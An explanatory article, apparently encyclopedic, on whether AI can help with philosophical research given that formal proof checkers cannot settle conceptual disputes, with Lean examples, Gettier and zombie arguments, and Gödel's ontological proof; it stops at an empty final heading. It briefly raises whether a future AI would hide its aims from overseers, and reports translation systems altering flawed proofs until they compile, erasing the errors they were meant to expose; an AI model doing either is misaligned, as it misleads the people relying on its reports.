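# AI assistance for conceptual and philosophical research, and why it resists formal verification

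## What conceptual research is, and what formal verification is

Conceptual research is work on questions such as what knowledge is, whether people have free will, or whether the right action is always the one with the best consequences. No experiment or calculation answers these questions. People make progress on them, when they do, by weighing arguments. Formal verification uses a computer to check mechanically that a conclusion follows from stated premises by stated rules. Mathematicians and engineers use it to rule out mistakes in reasoning, and AI developers can use it, along with other automatic checks, to train language models (AI systems that learn from text and can produce and evaluate it). These models have become strong at mathematics and programming, where such checks are available. Philosophers and AI researchers now ask whether the models could also help with conceptual research,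 for which nobody has a comparable check.

### Conceptual questions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable definition. Roughly, a question is conceptual if it has no realistically accessible ground truth (an answer known to be correct, against which other answers could be scored) and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

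Most of philosophy counts as conceptual research, including questions about ethics, free will and consciousness. Questions that don't count include whether a fast algorithm exists for splitting numbers into their prime factors, whether a given chemical can cause cancer, and whether the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed) is true. The Riemann hypothesis is extremely hard, but it falls outside conceptual research because mathematicians agree that a proof or a disproof would settle it.

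The definition leaves open whether conceptual questions have true answers. Humans may in fact have free will, but nobody can look up the answer to grade an argument for or against it. The second property excludes questions that are merely unanswerable. For example, nobody will ever learn how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died, and debating it wouldn't help. A conceptual question can also become an empirical one. Greek philosophers were debating whether matter consists of atoms more than two thousand years before physicists could measure anything relevant to the question.

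Many subjects, including voting theory, contain questions of both kinds. Suppose a committee wants a rule that combines its members' rankings of the candidates into a single group ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions: it works for every combination of individual rankings; it puts A above B whenever every voter does; its ordering of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two; and no single voter dictates the result. Anyone who doubts this can check the proof. The committee learns from the proof that it has to give up at least one condition, but not which one a fair rule could do without. Cooper and colleagues classify whether a set of voting axioms is inconsistent as a non-conceptual question, and what properties a voting rule should have as a conceptual one.

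### How philosophers work on them

In conceptual analysis, one of the oldest methods, a philosopher proposes necessary and sufficient conditions for a concept, and others look for a counterexample, a case that the definition classifies wrongly. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates draws from Cephalus the definition that justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received. Socrates then describes a friend who lends someone weapons while in his right mind, goes mad, and demands them back. Returning the weapons would be paying back what one has received, but Cephalus agrees that it would not be just, so the definition fails.

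His heir Polemarchus tries to fix the definition with an idea from the poet Simonides, that justice is giving each person his due. This turns out to mean doing good to friends and harm to enemies. Socrates objects that people misjudge who their friends are, so following this definition would lead them to help bad men and injure good ones. Polemarchus responds by defining a friend as someone who both seems good and is good. Socrates then argues that a just man harms nobody.

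Much philosophy still proceeds like this. The refutation of Cephalus rests on the claim that returning the weapons would be unjust, which Socrates presumes everyone would admit and Cephalus does admit. Nobody in the dialogue establishes it, so the case would have no force against someone who sincerely thought that the madman should have his weapons back.

Philosophers also construct cases for this purpose, often artificial ones. In the best-known thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, and most people find this permissible. In a second version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people recoil from this, although the number of deaths is the same. These reactions are hard to reconcile with consequentialism, the view that whether an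 action is right depends only on its consequences.

When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, a philosopher can revise either one, so the conflict alone doesn't settle how much trouble the principle is in. A consequentialist may amend the principle, or she may "bite the bullet", as philosophers put it, and conclude that pushing the man is right after all. The political philosopher John Rawls described this back-and-forth as a method. Its goal is reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone has adjusted general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers use it far more often than they explicitly endorse it.

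Rawls started from "considered" judgements, meaning those of a person who is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain from the answer. In what he called narrow equilibrium, the thinker looks for principles that match those judgements and changes little else. In wide equilibrium, the version that he and most of his followers defend, the thinker must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other sciences, and may revise any initial judgement along the way. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process.

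Reflective equilibrium is awkward to verify for two reasons. First, it ends when one person's beliefs fit together, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that two careful people who start from different judgements will end with the same ones. Second, most of its defenders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, refuse to specify in advance which judgements count as justified, because they want the process itself to decide. A mechanical check needs its rules before it starts, but in reflective equilibrium the rules are themselves open to revision.

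The methods so far mostly try to say what existing concepts cover, while conceptual engineering can also change them. Chalmers, in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, defines it as the "design, implementation, and evaluation of concepts", which includes both inventing new concepts and repairing old ones. The *Conceptual Engineering* page on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, distinguishes asking what a concept such as knowledge, race or gender does mean from asking what it should mean. An essay in the magazine The Philosopher traces the idea to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to make concepts such as temperature, species and probability more precise and more useful for stating scientific laws. Sally Haslanger later asked whether social concepts could be improved too.

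A counterexample does not necessarily refute a proposal to redefine a concept. A biologist who redefines "species" so that a few familiar groupings no longer count may have decided that the new concept is worth the loss. People judge the new definition by how well it serves a purpose, and they can disagree about the purpose.

### Valid and sound arguments

All of these methods use arguments, which can fail by being invalid or by having false premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of an argument that every toaster is a time machine, because every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold is a time machine. The argument is valid, since nobody could consistently accept both premises and deny the conclusion,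 but its premises are false, so it gives no reason to believe the conclusion.

The footbridge argument is similar: the right action is always the one that saves the most lives; pushing the man saves the most lives; therefore pushing the man is the right action. The inference is valid, and the dispute is entirely about the first premise. An argument can also fail because its inference is invalid. Most people would accept the premises of "All basketballs are round; the Earth is round; therefore the Earth is a basketball", but the conclusion does not follow.

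On the usual view, an argument's validity depends only on its form, which is what remains after one replaces words such as "toaster" with letters. The form of an ordinary sentence can be hard to identify. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" may mean that they are paying dignitaries a visit or that they are themselves dignitaries on a visit, and different conclusions follow from each reading. Logicians therefore write arguments in artificial languages that remove such ambiguity. Formalisation is the translation of a claim or argument into such a language. Checking a formalised inference takes no understanding of the subject, and a computer can do it.

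### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is the one mathematicians use most; Isabelle is another. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the Lean project's textbook, distinguishes between using a computer to help find a proof and using it to help verify that a supposed proof is correct. Programs built to search for proofs have often given up some reliability for speed. A proof assistant puts verification first and requires each step to be justified from basic axioms and rules.

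Three things are involved: a statement in a formal language, a proof in the same language, and a small program, the kernel, that compares the two. Here is a complete example from the course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*:

```
theorem modus_ponens {P Q : Prop} : (P → Q) → P → Q :=
  fun f p => f p
```

The first line is the statement that, for any two propositions P and Q, if P implies Q and P is true, then Q is true. The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so the author names that function f, names the proof of P p, and applies f to p. The kernel confirms that the result is a proof of Q. If the author had written only "p" at the end, Lean would have rejected it, because p is a proof of P rather than Q. P and Q can stand for any propositions, including claims about justice, and the kernel can check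 the proof without information about what they mean.

Real proofs are much longer, and they draw on a shared library. Lean's main library, Mathlib, held about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in 2026, according to the same notes. None of this makes the kernel bigger, because every theorem in the library has already passed the same check. The designers keep the kernel small so that people can read all of it, since everything else depends on it. The kernel can still have bugs. A release note from Lean (2026) describes one, fixed that July, that could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted.

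Formal verification holds proofs to a stricter standard than ordinary mathematical writing does. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, rewrote five classical results of statistics in Lean and describes what this required. In a journal article, an author can simply write "by dominated convergence", the name of a standard theorem about limits of integrals. In Lean, the author has to state and prove four conditions of the theorem separately, and the program reports any that are missing. The author may leave a gap only by marking it with a special keyword. Lean still compiles the proof, but it issues a warning and records that the theorem depends on an unproved step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 machine-written proofs because they relied on such placeholders, although Lean had compiled all 44.

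The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it, which is why proof assistants work so well with language models. Coretto describes a process in which a model generates more candidate proofs than any person could write, the kernel rejects the invalid ones, and the error messages guide the next attempt. The conclusion of an accepted proof is only as certain as its premises, because the kernel checks that the conclusion follows from them, not that they are true.

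### How language models learn, and where checks come in

Developers train language models in three main ways, usually one after another. The first is imitation. The model predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. The second uses human preference. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. The third uses verifiable rewards, which are training signals from an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs software tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely to recur. The check has to be automatic because this kind of training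 produces far more attempts than people could read. It also has to be accurate, because if it rewards bad answers, the model will learn to give them.

Cooper and colleagues observe that the rapid progress of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came on tasks with verifiable feedback, such as coding and mathematics. No program can check whether utilitarianism is true. Models can still be trained by imitation and on human preferences, but both methods have weaknesses. The text that models imitate presumably includes bad philosophy as well as good. Training a model to please its users can make its judgement worse, and safety training might make it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas, which is a large part of a philosopher's job. Cooper and colleagues offer these as reasons for doubt about how a model will behave, not as measured effects.

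### Who wants the help

AI assistance could save academic philosophers a good deal of labour. Wide reflective equilibrium requires considering more principles, objections and background theories than anyone can get through in a lifetime, and each new objection tends to prompt new variants of the principle that also need examining. A system that could find a fatal counterexample early, or notice that two of an author's commitments conflict, would help even if it never settled a philosophical question.

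The other group is AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. They run many experiments, but experiments can't yet answer some of their questions, such as whether a system far more capable than any existing one would hide its aims from the people who oversee it. Researchers can study present systems for hints, but they need an argument to get from those hints to a conclusion about a future system, and somebody has to judge whether that argument is good. Other questions are fully conceptual, for instance where persuasion ends and manipulation begins when an AI system argues much better than the person it is talking to. Cooper and colleagues connect their project to a strategy they call differential acceleration, in which developers would deliberately speed up AI skills that are likely to do good, preferably ones that add little to a system's general power.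 They count reasoning about conceptual questions among these skills.

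## Why a proof checker cannot settle a philosophical question

A proof assistant checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which philosophers seldom disagree about. Two famous arguments, one about knowledge and one about consciousness, show where they do disagree. Both are short enough to write out in full, and a computer can check either almost instantly.

### Knowledge as justified true belief

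On a traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. A person knows a proposition p exactly when p is true, she believes p, and she has good reasons for believing it. With K for "she knows p", B for "she believes p" and J for "she is justified in believing p", the definition is:

K ↔ (p ∧ B ∧ J)

The double arrow means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and".

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, a three-page paper with two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith has good reasons for his belief, but it is true by luck. Gettier thought this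 was clearly not knowledge, and most philosophers agreed.

The whole refutation fits into a few lines of Lean:

```
theorem gettier {p B J K : Prop}
    (jtb : K ↔ p ∧ B ∧ J)
    (truth : p) (belief : B) (justified : J)
    (verdict : ¬K) : False :=
  verdict (jtb.mpr ⟨truth, belief, justified⟩)
```

Each item in round brackets before the final colon is an assumption: the definition, the three facts about Smith's belief, and the verdict that he lacks knowledge (¬K, where ¬ means "not"). "False" is Lean's name for a contradiction. The last line derives K from the definition and the three facts, which contradicts the verdict. Lean therefore confirms that the five assumptions cannot all be true, but this gives no reason to drop the definition rather than one of the others. Without the verdict, the definition and the facts yield a proof that Smith does know that the man who will get the job has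 ten coins, and Lean accepts that proof too. The refutation depends on ¬K, which Gettier reached by thinking about the case, without deriving it from anything.

Someone who wants to keep the definition can reject a different assumption. Smith reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job, so perhaps his conclusion was not justified. Gettier anticipated this objection. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that whatever she correctly deduces from a justified belief is also justified. Both assumptions are plausible, but an opponent can deny either.

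Other philosophers tried to repair the definition by adding a condition, such as that the person's reasoning must not rely on a falsehood. Alvin Goldman discussed a case in 1976 that causes trouble for this condition. A man drives through a district full of barn façades, painted fronts with nothing behind them, and happens to look at the only real barn. He believes it is a barn and seems to rely on no falsehood, but many philosophers judge that he doesn't know it is one. Others think he does, so philosophers disagree about the judgement that is supposed to test the definition.

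### The zombie argument

The second argument is against physicalism, roughly the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical. David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). A zombie, in this argument, is a creature physically identical to a conscious person but without any experiences. It would behave exactly as the person does, including complaining of toothache.

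Let P be a complete physical description of the world and Q the claim that someone is conscious. The symbol ◇ means "it is possible that" and □ means "it is necessary that", where "possible" covers any way the world could have been, even with other laws of nature. The argument then runs:

1. P ∧ ¬Q is conceivable.
2. If P ∧ ¬Q is conceivable, then ◇(P ∧ ¬Q).
3. If physicalism is true, then □(P → Q).
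4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

The first two premises imply that P could be true without Q, so □(P → Q) is false. The third premise then implies that physicalism is false. A proof assistant would accept this derivation as valid.

Philosophers have attacked every premise. Daniel Dennett held that people only think they can conceive of zombies, because they haven't imagined the physical duplicate in enough detail. Many physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They compare zombies to water that isn't H₂O, which people could conceive of before chemists discovered water's composition, but which was never possible because water is H₂O. Chalmers replies that those people were imagining something possible, a different liquid that looks and tastes like water, and wrongly describing it as water. He thinks this explanation doesn't work for pain, because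 anything that feels like pain is pain. The third premise has fewer opponents. Some philosophers suspect that physics describes only what matter does, and that its underlying nature accounts for consciousness. If so, a creature could match a person in everything that physics describes and still be unconscious. Whether this would refute physicalism depends on whether that underlying nature counts as physical.

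### What a formal check leaves open

Mathematicians can build on premises that nearly all of them accept. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) points out that first-order logic and a standard list of axioms for sets can express almost all of mathematics. Philosophers have no such list. One of the two arguments above rests on a verdict about Smith, and the other on a claim about what people can conceive. Nobody has derived either premise from something the other side already accepts.

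A formula also has to represent the concept that people were arguing about, and no formal test can confirm that it does. The letter J in the Lean version could mean that Smith can cite good reasons, or that he formed his belief in a way that usually leads to the truth, and philosophers disagree about which of these justification is. "Conceivable" is also ambiguous. If it means that a person notices no contradiction when she imagines a zombie, the first premise of the zombie argument is easy to accept but the second looks weak, since people often miss contradictions. If it means that no amount of further reasoning would turn up a contradiction, the second premise is stronger but the first is much harder to establish. Cooper and colleagues list whether a formalisation faithfully represents an intuitive concept as a conceptual question in its own right. Anyone who wants to settle a philosophical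 dispute by formalising it therefore has to answer another philosophical question first.

Even after the premises and symbols are fixed, anyone who dislikes the conclusion of a valid argument can reject a premise instead. A physicalist can run the zombie argument backwards, starting from physicalism and concluding that zombies are either inconceivable or impossible. Atheists treat the ontological argument for God's existence the same way, including the versions that computers have checked. Keith Frankish illustrated this in 2007 with "anti-zombies", purely physical duplicates of people that are conscious. If anti-zombies are conceivable, and conceivability implies possibility, then physical facts can be enough for consciousness, as physicalists believe. A proof assistant would accept both the zombie and anti-zombie arguments, so people would still have to decide which of the two creatures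 they can really conceive.

Concepts may also change while people are arguing. For Descartes, matter was whatever takes up space, while a physicalist today must also count fields and quantum states as physical. Carl Hempel saw that this creates a dilemma for physicalists. If "physical" means what current physics describes, then physicalism is probably false, because current physics is incomplete. If it means what a finished physics would describe, nobody knows what physicalism is committed to. A formalisation of the zombie argument obscures this difficulty by using the letter P for the physical facts without specifying what "physical" means.

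Finally, experiments can't decide between the premises. An engineer whose formal model of a bridge is wrong will find out when the bridge sags, but a zombie would by definition pass every physical test that a conscious person passes. Edouard Machery and colleagues (2017) found that most participants in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States denied that the characters in Gettier's cases had knowledge. This is evidence that the judgement isn't peculiar to English-speaking philosophers. But the study can't rule out that the participants were all mistaken, because it measured their opinions and had no independent record of whether the characters had knowledge. AI researchers call tasks with clear success criteria crisp and tasks without them fuzzy, and by that definition both disputes are fuzzy.

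### How much philosophers disagree

If these gaps matter in practice, we would expect philosophers to still be divided after long debate, and they are. For *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in 2020, and 1,785 (23%) responded. The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned toward each answer. Respondents could endorse several answers to some questions, so some rows don't add up to 100.

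| Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Mind | physicalism 51.9; non-physicalism 32.1; other 15.9 |
| Zombies | inconceivable 16.4; conceivable but not possible 36.5; possible 24.4; other 22.5 |
| Analysis of knowledge | justified true belief 23.6; another analysis 32.2; no analysis 30.6; other 13.9 |
| Normative ethics | deontology 32.1; consequentialism 30.6; virtue ethics 37.0; other 18.2 |
| Logic | classical 53.6; non-classical 26.4; other 24.2 |

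(Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do.)

The answers on zombies correspond closely to the premises of the argument. About a sixth of respondents reject the first premise, more than a third grant it but reject the second, and about a quarter accept both. More surprisingly, almost a quarter of respondents still favour the analysis of knowledge that Gettier attacked, although philosophers often cite his paper as their clearest refutation. Some of these respondents may mean something stronger by "justified" than he did. The row on logic matters because a proof assistant has to apply some rules of inference, and a sizeable minority of philosophers lean toward rules other than the standard ones.

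Among respondents who had also taken an earlier survey in 2009, the net change was under two percentage points for most positions. Bourget and Chalmers take this as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views, though changes in opposite directions cancel out in a net figure. The low response rate could also have skewed the results, and multiple-choice questions are a crude way to record a philosophical position. But only a very large bias could produce these figures if philosophers actually agreed.

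Chalmers had used the 2009 results in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015). His premises are that philosophers have not largely converged on answers to the big questions, and that where people have not converged, they have not converged on the truth. His claim is about convergence compared with the hard sciences, and he allows that philosophy makes other kinds of progress, such as sharper distinctions and better arguments. Part of his explanation, which the zombie argument illustrates, is that an opponent can nearly always reject some premise of a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion without giving up much. A good argument usually leads to what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which both sides understand better what they have to deny.

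Daniel Stoljar, in *Philosophical Progress* (2017), replies that philosophers have answered many big questions and that people overlook this because similar questions take their place. Descartes and a present-day physicalist both work on "the mind–body problem", but they have different theories of matter in mind, and the shared name can make an answer to the old problem hard to spot. Timothy Williamson, in *Model-Building in Philosophy* (2017), objects to the standard of success. He argues that philosophers, like researchers in many sciences, make progress by building better simplified models, without ever finding a law that has no exceptions. Successful parts of philosophy may also stop being called philosophy. Chalmers accepts that many sciences began that way, but the questions that remained in philosophy are still open.

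Philosophers are mildly optimistic about progress in their field. In the 2020 survey, 41.7% answered that there is a lot, 46.6% a little and 3.8% none. Stoljar and Williamson make a good case against the claim that philosophy makes no progress, but neither provides a procedure that would end the dispute over zombies.

### Definitions change in mathematics too

This contrast may make mathematics look more settled than it is. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), Imre Lakatos used an imaginary classroom to retell the history of Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof, and a pupil then offers a counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle.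 It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the total is 4.

Another pupil responds that the hollow cube is a "monster", not a polyhedron, and offers a new definition that excludes it. More counterexamples and definitions follow. Lakatos thought it more fruitful to go back to the proof and find the step that fails for the counterexample. The proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. So the theorem is restricted to polyhedra whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed.

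Much of this resembles the discussion between Socrates and Polemarchus. The mathematicians hadn't agreed in advance on what a polyhedron is, and they learned what they wanted the word to mean by trying to prove things about it. But once they had separated the various kinds of surface, they could state a result for each. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0 where a cube gives 2, provided that none of the frame's faces has a hole in it, and a general formula now covers both. Nobody needs to establish which of the two is the true polyhedron. When people ask what knowledge is, however, they want to know which definition is right, and listing what follows from each one doesn't settle that question.

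Mathematics also has questions that its standard axioms do not settle. The most famous is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms neither refute nor prove it. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether it has a determinate truth-value, 37.7% of those who answered favoured yes and 28.7% favoured no. People try to settle such questions by arguing about which new axioms to adopt, and those arguments closely resemble philosophical ones.

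### What a machine-checked proof proves

Mathematicians who use proof assistants also face a version of the problem of faithful translation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) compares it to a problem in software, where engineers have long known that a formal proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem using three Lean versions of the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges) attains its maximum. The first is faithful. The second omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes it false because a function on an empty set has no maximum. The third is unrelated to the theorem and amounts to the claim that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because the same point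 will do. Current systems for automatically translating mathematics into Lean accept all three as valid output. Lean would expose the false version only when someone tried and failed to prove it, and it would certify the trivial one immediately.

Translation can also hide a flaw in an argument by repairing it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was that a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, stopped a step from compiling, so the system revised the step until it compiled and removed the mistake it was supposed to find. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, got a similar result from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave it a true statement about the polynomial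 x³ − x² − x + 1 with a proof based on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

Bastounis and colleagues also examined a much larger case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, and published both written and Lean versions. Bastounis and colleagues found places where the two differ. For example, one estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does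 contain a solution, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds more results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more as it obtained them.

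OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within a day of releasing 722 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for research at this level (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that nobody has verified in Lean (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). For the results that had been verified in Lean, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

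That confirmation is a small task, however. One of the manuscripts contains a major result about the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. The written proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes up nine lines and uses the definition of the function already in Lean's shared library. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for rigging. A specialist can read the nine lines and decide whether they express the intended claim, and the kernel checks the proof. Philosophers could also write a nine-line statement about knowledge, but they have no accepted definition of knowledge to put in a library, and finding one was the purpose of the inquiry.

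Mathematicians also respond to objections differently than philosophers do. OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts after critics found errors in them, and did not reply that it had different intuitions. Physicalists have argued since 1996 that Chalmers's second premise is false, but he has had no comparable reason to withdraw his argument.

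## Formalising philosophical arguments in proof assistants

In the seventeenth century Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped that philosophers would settle their disputes by calculation. He planned a language with a symbol for every concept and a calculus for reasoning in it, so that two people who disagreed could say "Calculemus", let us calculate. The disputes over knowledge and zombies give good reason to doubt that this would work, since the two sides would start from different premises. A small group of philosophers and computer scientists has nevertheless carried out part of his programme, under the name computational metaphysics. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, claim that a computer can "partially fulfill" Leibniz's dictum by checking the arguments on each side, while people still have to discuss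 the concepts and axioms.

The best reason to do this work is that people are unreliable at checking long arguments. Philosophers can agree that a conclusion follows and still be wrong, especially when an argument has eight axioms and definitions that refer to one another. A computer can also list the premises a proof used, so critics know which ones are worth attacking. Once an argument is machine-readable, a researcher can drop an axiom or change a definition and often see within seconds what still follows. Few people would do that by hand for dozens of variants.

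Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, recount two early successes with Prover9, a program that searches for proofs. Branden Fitelson and Edward Zalta used it to find an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that a paper had left as an exercise for readers. Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta entered a three-premise reconstruction of Anselm's eleventh-century argument for God's existence, and the program derived the conclusion from just one premise, so critics of the reconstruction can ignore the other two.

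### Modal logic inside ordinary logic

Many arguments in metaphysics are about what is possible or necessary. Logicians write them in modal logic, which adds the symbols ◇ and □ to ordinary logic. Most provers and proof assistants handle only ordinary logic, so Benzmüller and the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson defined the modal symbols in ordinary logic, a technique called a shallow semantical embedding.

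The technique relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "It is raining" is true at some worlds and false at others, so one can treat it as a function that takes a world and returns true or false. "It is not raining" is then the function that returns the opposite at each world. "Necessarily p" is another such function. At a world w, it returns true exactly when p is true at every world accessible from w, meaning every world that counts as possible from the standpoint of w. With R w v for "v is accessible from w", the definitions are:

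□p = λw. ∀v (R w v → p v)

◇p = λw. ∃v (R w v ∧ p v)

Here λw means "the function that takes a world w and returns what follows", ∀ means "for every", and ∃ means "there is". The right-hand sides contain no modal symbols, so an ordinary prover can work with them. A modal formula is valid if it is true at every world.

In Lean, the definition of □ and a first theorem about it look like this:

```
variable {World : Type} (R : World → World → Prop)

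def box (p : World → Prop) : World → Prop :=
  fun w => ∀ v, R w v → p v

theorem necessary_is_true (refl : ∀ w, R w w)
    (p : World → Prop) (w : World) : box R p w → p w :=
  fun h => h w (refl w)
```

The theorem is that whatever is necessary is true, provided that every world is accessible from itself. The proof takes one step, because h gives p at every world accessible from w, and w is one of those worlds. The theorem fails without the proviso. If no world is accessible from w, then p is necessary at w, because there is no accessible world where it is false, but p can still be false at w itself. Isabelle includes a program, Nitpick, that searches for such countermodels automatically.

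Conditions on accessibility therefore determine which modal logic one is using. The weakest standard logic, K, imposes no conditions. KB requires accessibility to be symmetric, so that if v is accessible from w, then w is accessible from v. S4 requires that every world be accessible from itself and that accessibility be transitive, meaning that whatever is accessible from an accessible world is accessible too. S5 requires all three. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026), students can switch between these logics by changing the conditions, and see that a theorem of one logic can have a countermodel in another.

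The same method works for higher-order logics, in which we can make claims about all properties as well as all individuals. Gödel's argument for God's existence needs such a logic.

### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument is an attempt to prove God's existence without evidence from experience. Kurt Gödel wrote a short one in notes dated 1970, and the logician Dana Scott transcribed it with some changes. Gödel defined a God-like being as one that has every positive property. He said little about what makes a property positive, but he stated several axioms about positive properties.

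The table gives Scott's version. P(φ) means that the property φ is positive, and the axioms hold for all properties φ and ψ.

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Of a property and its negation, exactly one is positive | P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ) |
| A2 | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive | P(φ) ∧ □∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x)) → P(ψ) |
| D1 | A God-like being has every positive property | G(x) ↔ ∀φ(P(φ) → φ(x)) |
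| A3 | Being God-like is positive | P(G) |
| A4 | Positive properties are necessarily positive | P(φ) → □P(φ) |
| D2 | An essence of x is a property that x has and that necessarily implies all of x's properties | φ ess x ↔ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ(ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y))) |
| D3 | x necessarily exists if, for each essence of x, there is necessarily something that has it | NE(x) ↔ ∀φ(φ ess x → □∃y φ(y)) |
| A5 | Necessary existence is positive | P(NE) |

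The proof first shows that every positive property is possible, meaning that something could have it. Suppose φ is positive but nothing could have it. Then, trivially, anything with φ would also lack φ, so φ necessarily implies its own negation. By A2 the negation is positive too, which A1 rules out. Since being God-like is positive, a God-like being is possible.

Next, being God-like is an essence of any God-like being x. If x had a property that was not positive, the negation of that property would be positive by A1, and x would have the negation as well. So all of x's properties are positive. By A4 they are also positive at every accessible world, so any God-like being there has them. Being God-like therefore necessarily implies every property of x.

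Suppose a God-like being exists at some world. By A5 it has necessary existence, so a God-like being exists at every world accessible from there. Since a God-like being is possible, one exists at some world v accessible from ours. If accessibility is symmetric, our world is accessible from v, so a God-like being exists here. The same reasoning applied to our world shows that a God-like being exists at every world accessible from ours, which is written □∃x G(x).

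Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote this proof out in full detail in 2013 and encoded the axioms and definitions using the embedding. They used Nitpick to confirm that the axioms and definitions are consistent, and the automatic provers LEO-II and Satallax to prove the theorems. They also formalised the argument in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle, and presented the work at a conference in 2014.

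The computer treatment also showed that the argument works with weaker assumptions than it seemed to require. Logicians had usually set it in S5, but KB is enough because the proof only requires accessibility to be symmetric. Doubts about whether accessibility is transitive therefore don't affect the argument. *Applying Second-Order Quantifier Elimination in Inspecting Gödel's Ontological Proof* (2021), a separate study with different software, found that the proof uses only half of the definition of God-likeness. It relies on God-like beings having all positive properties, but not on everything with all positive properties being God-like.

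### The contradiction in Gödel's notes

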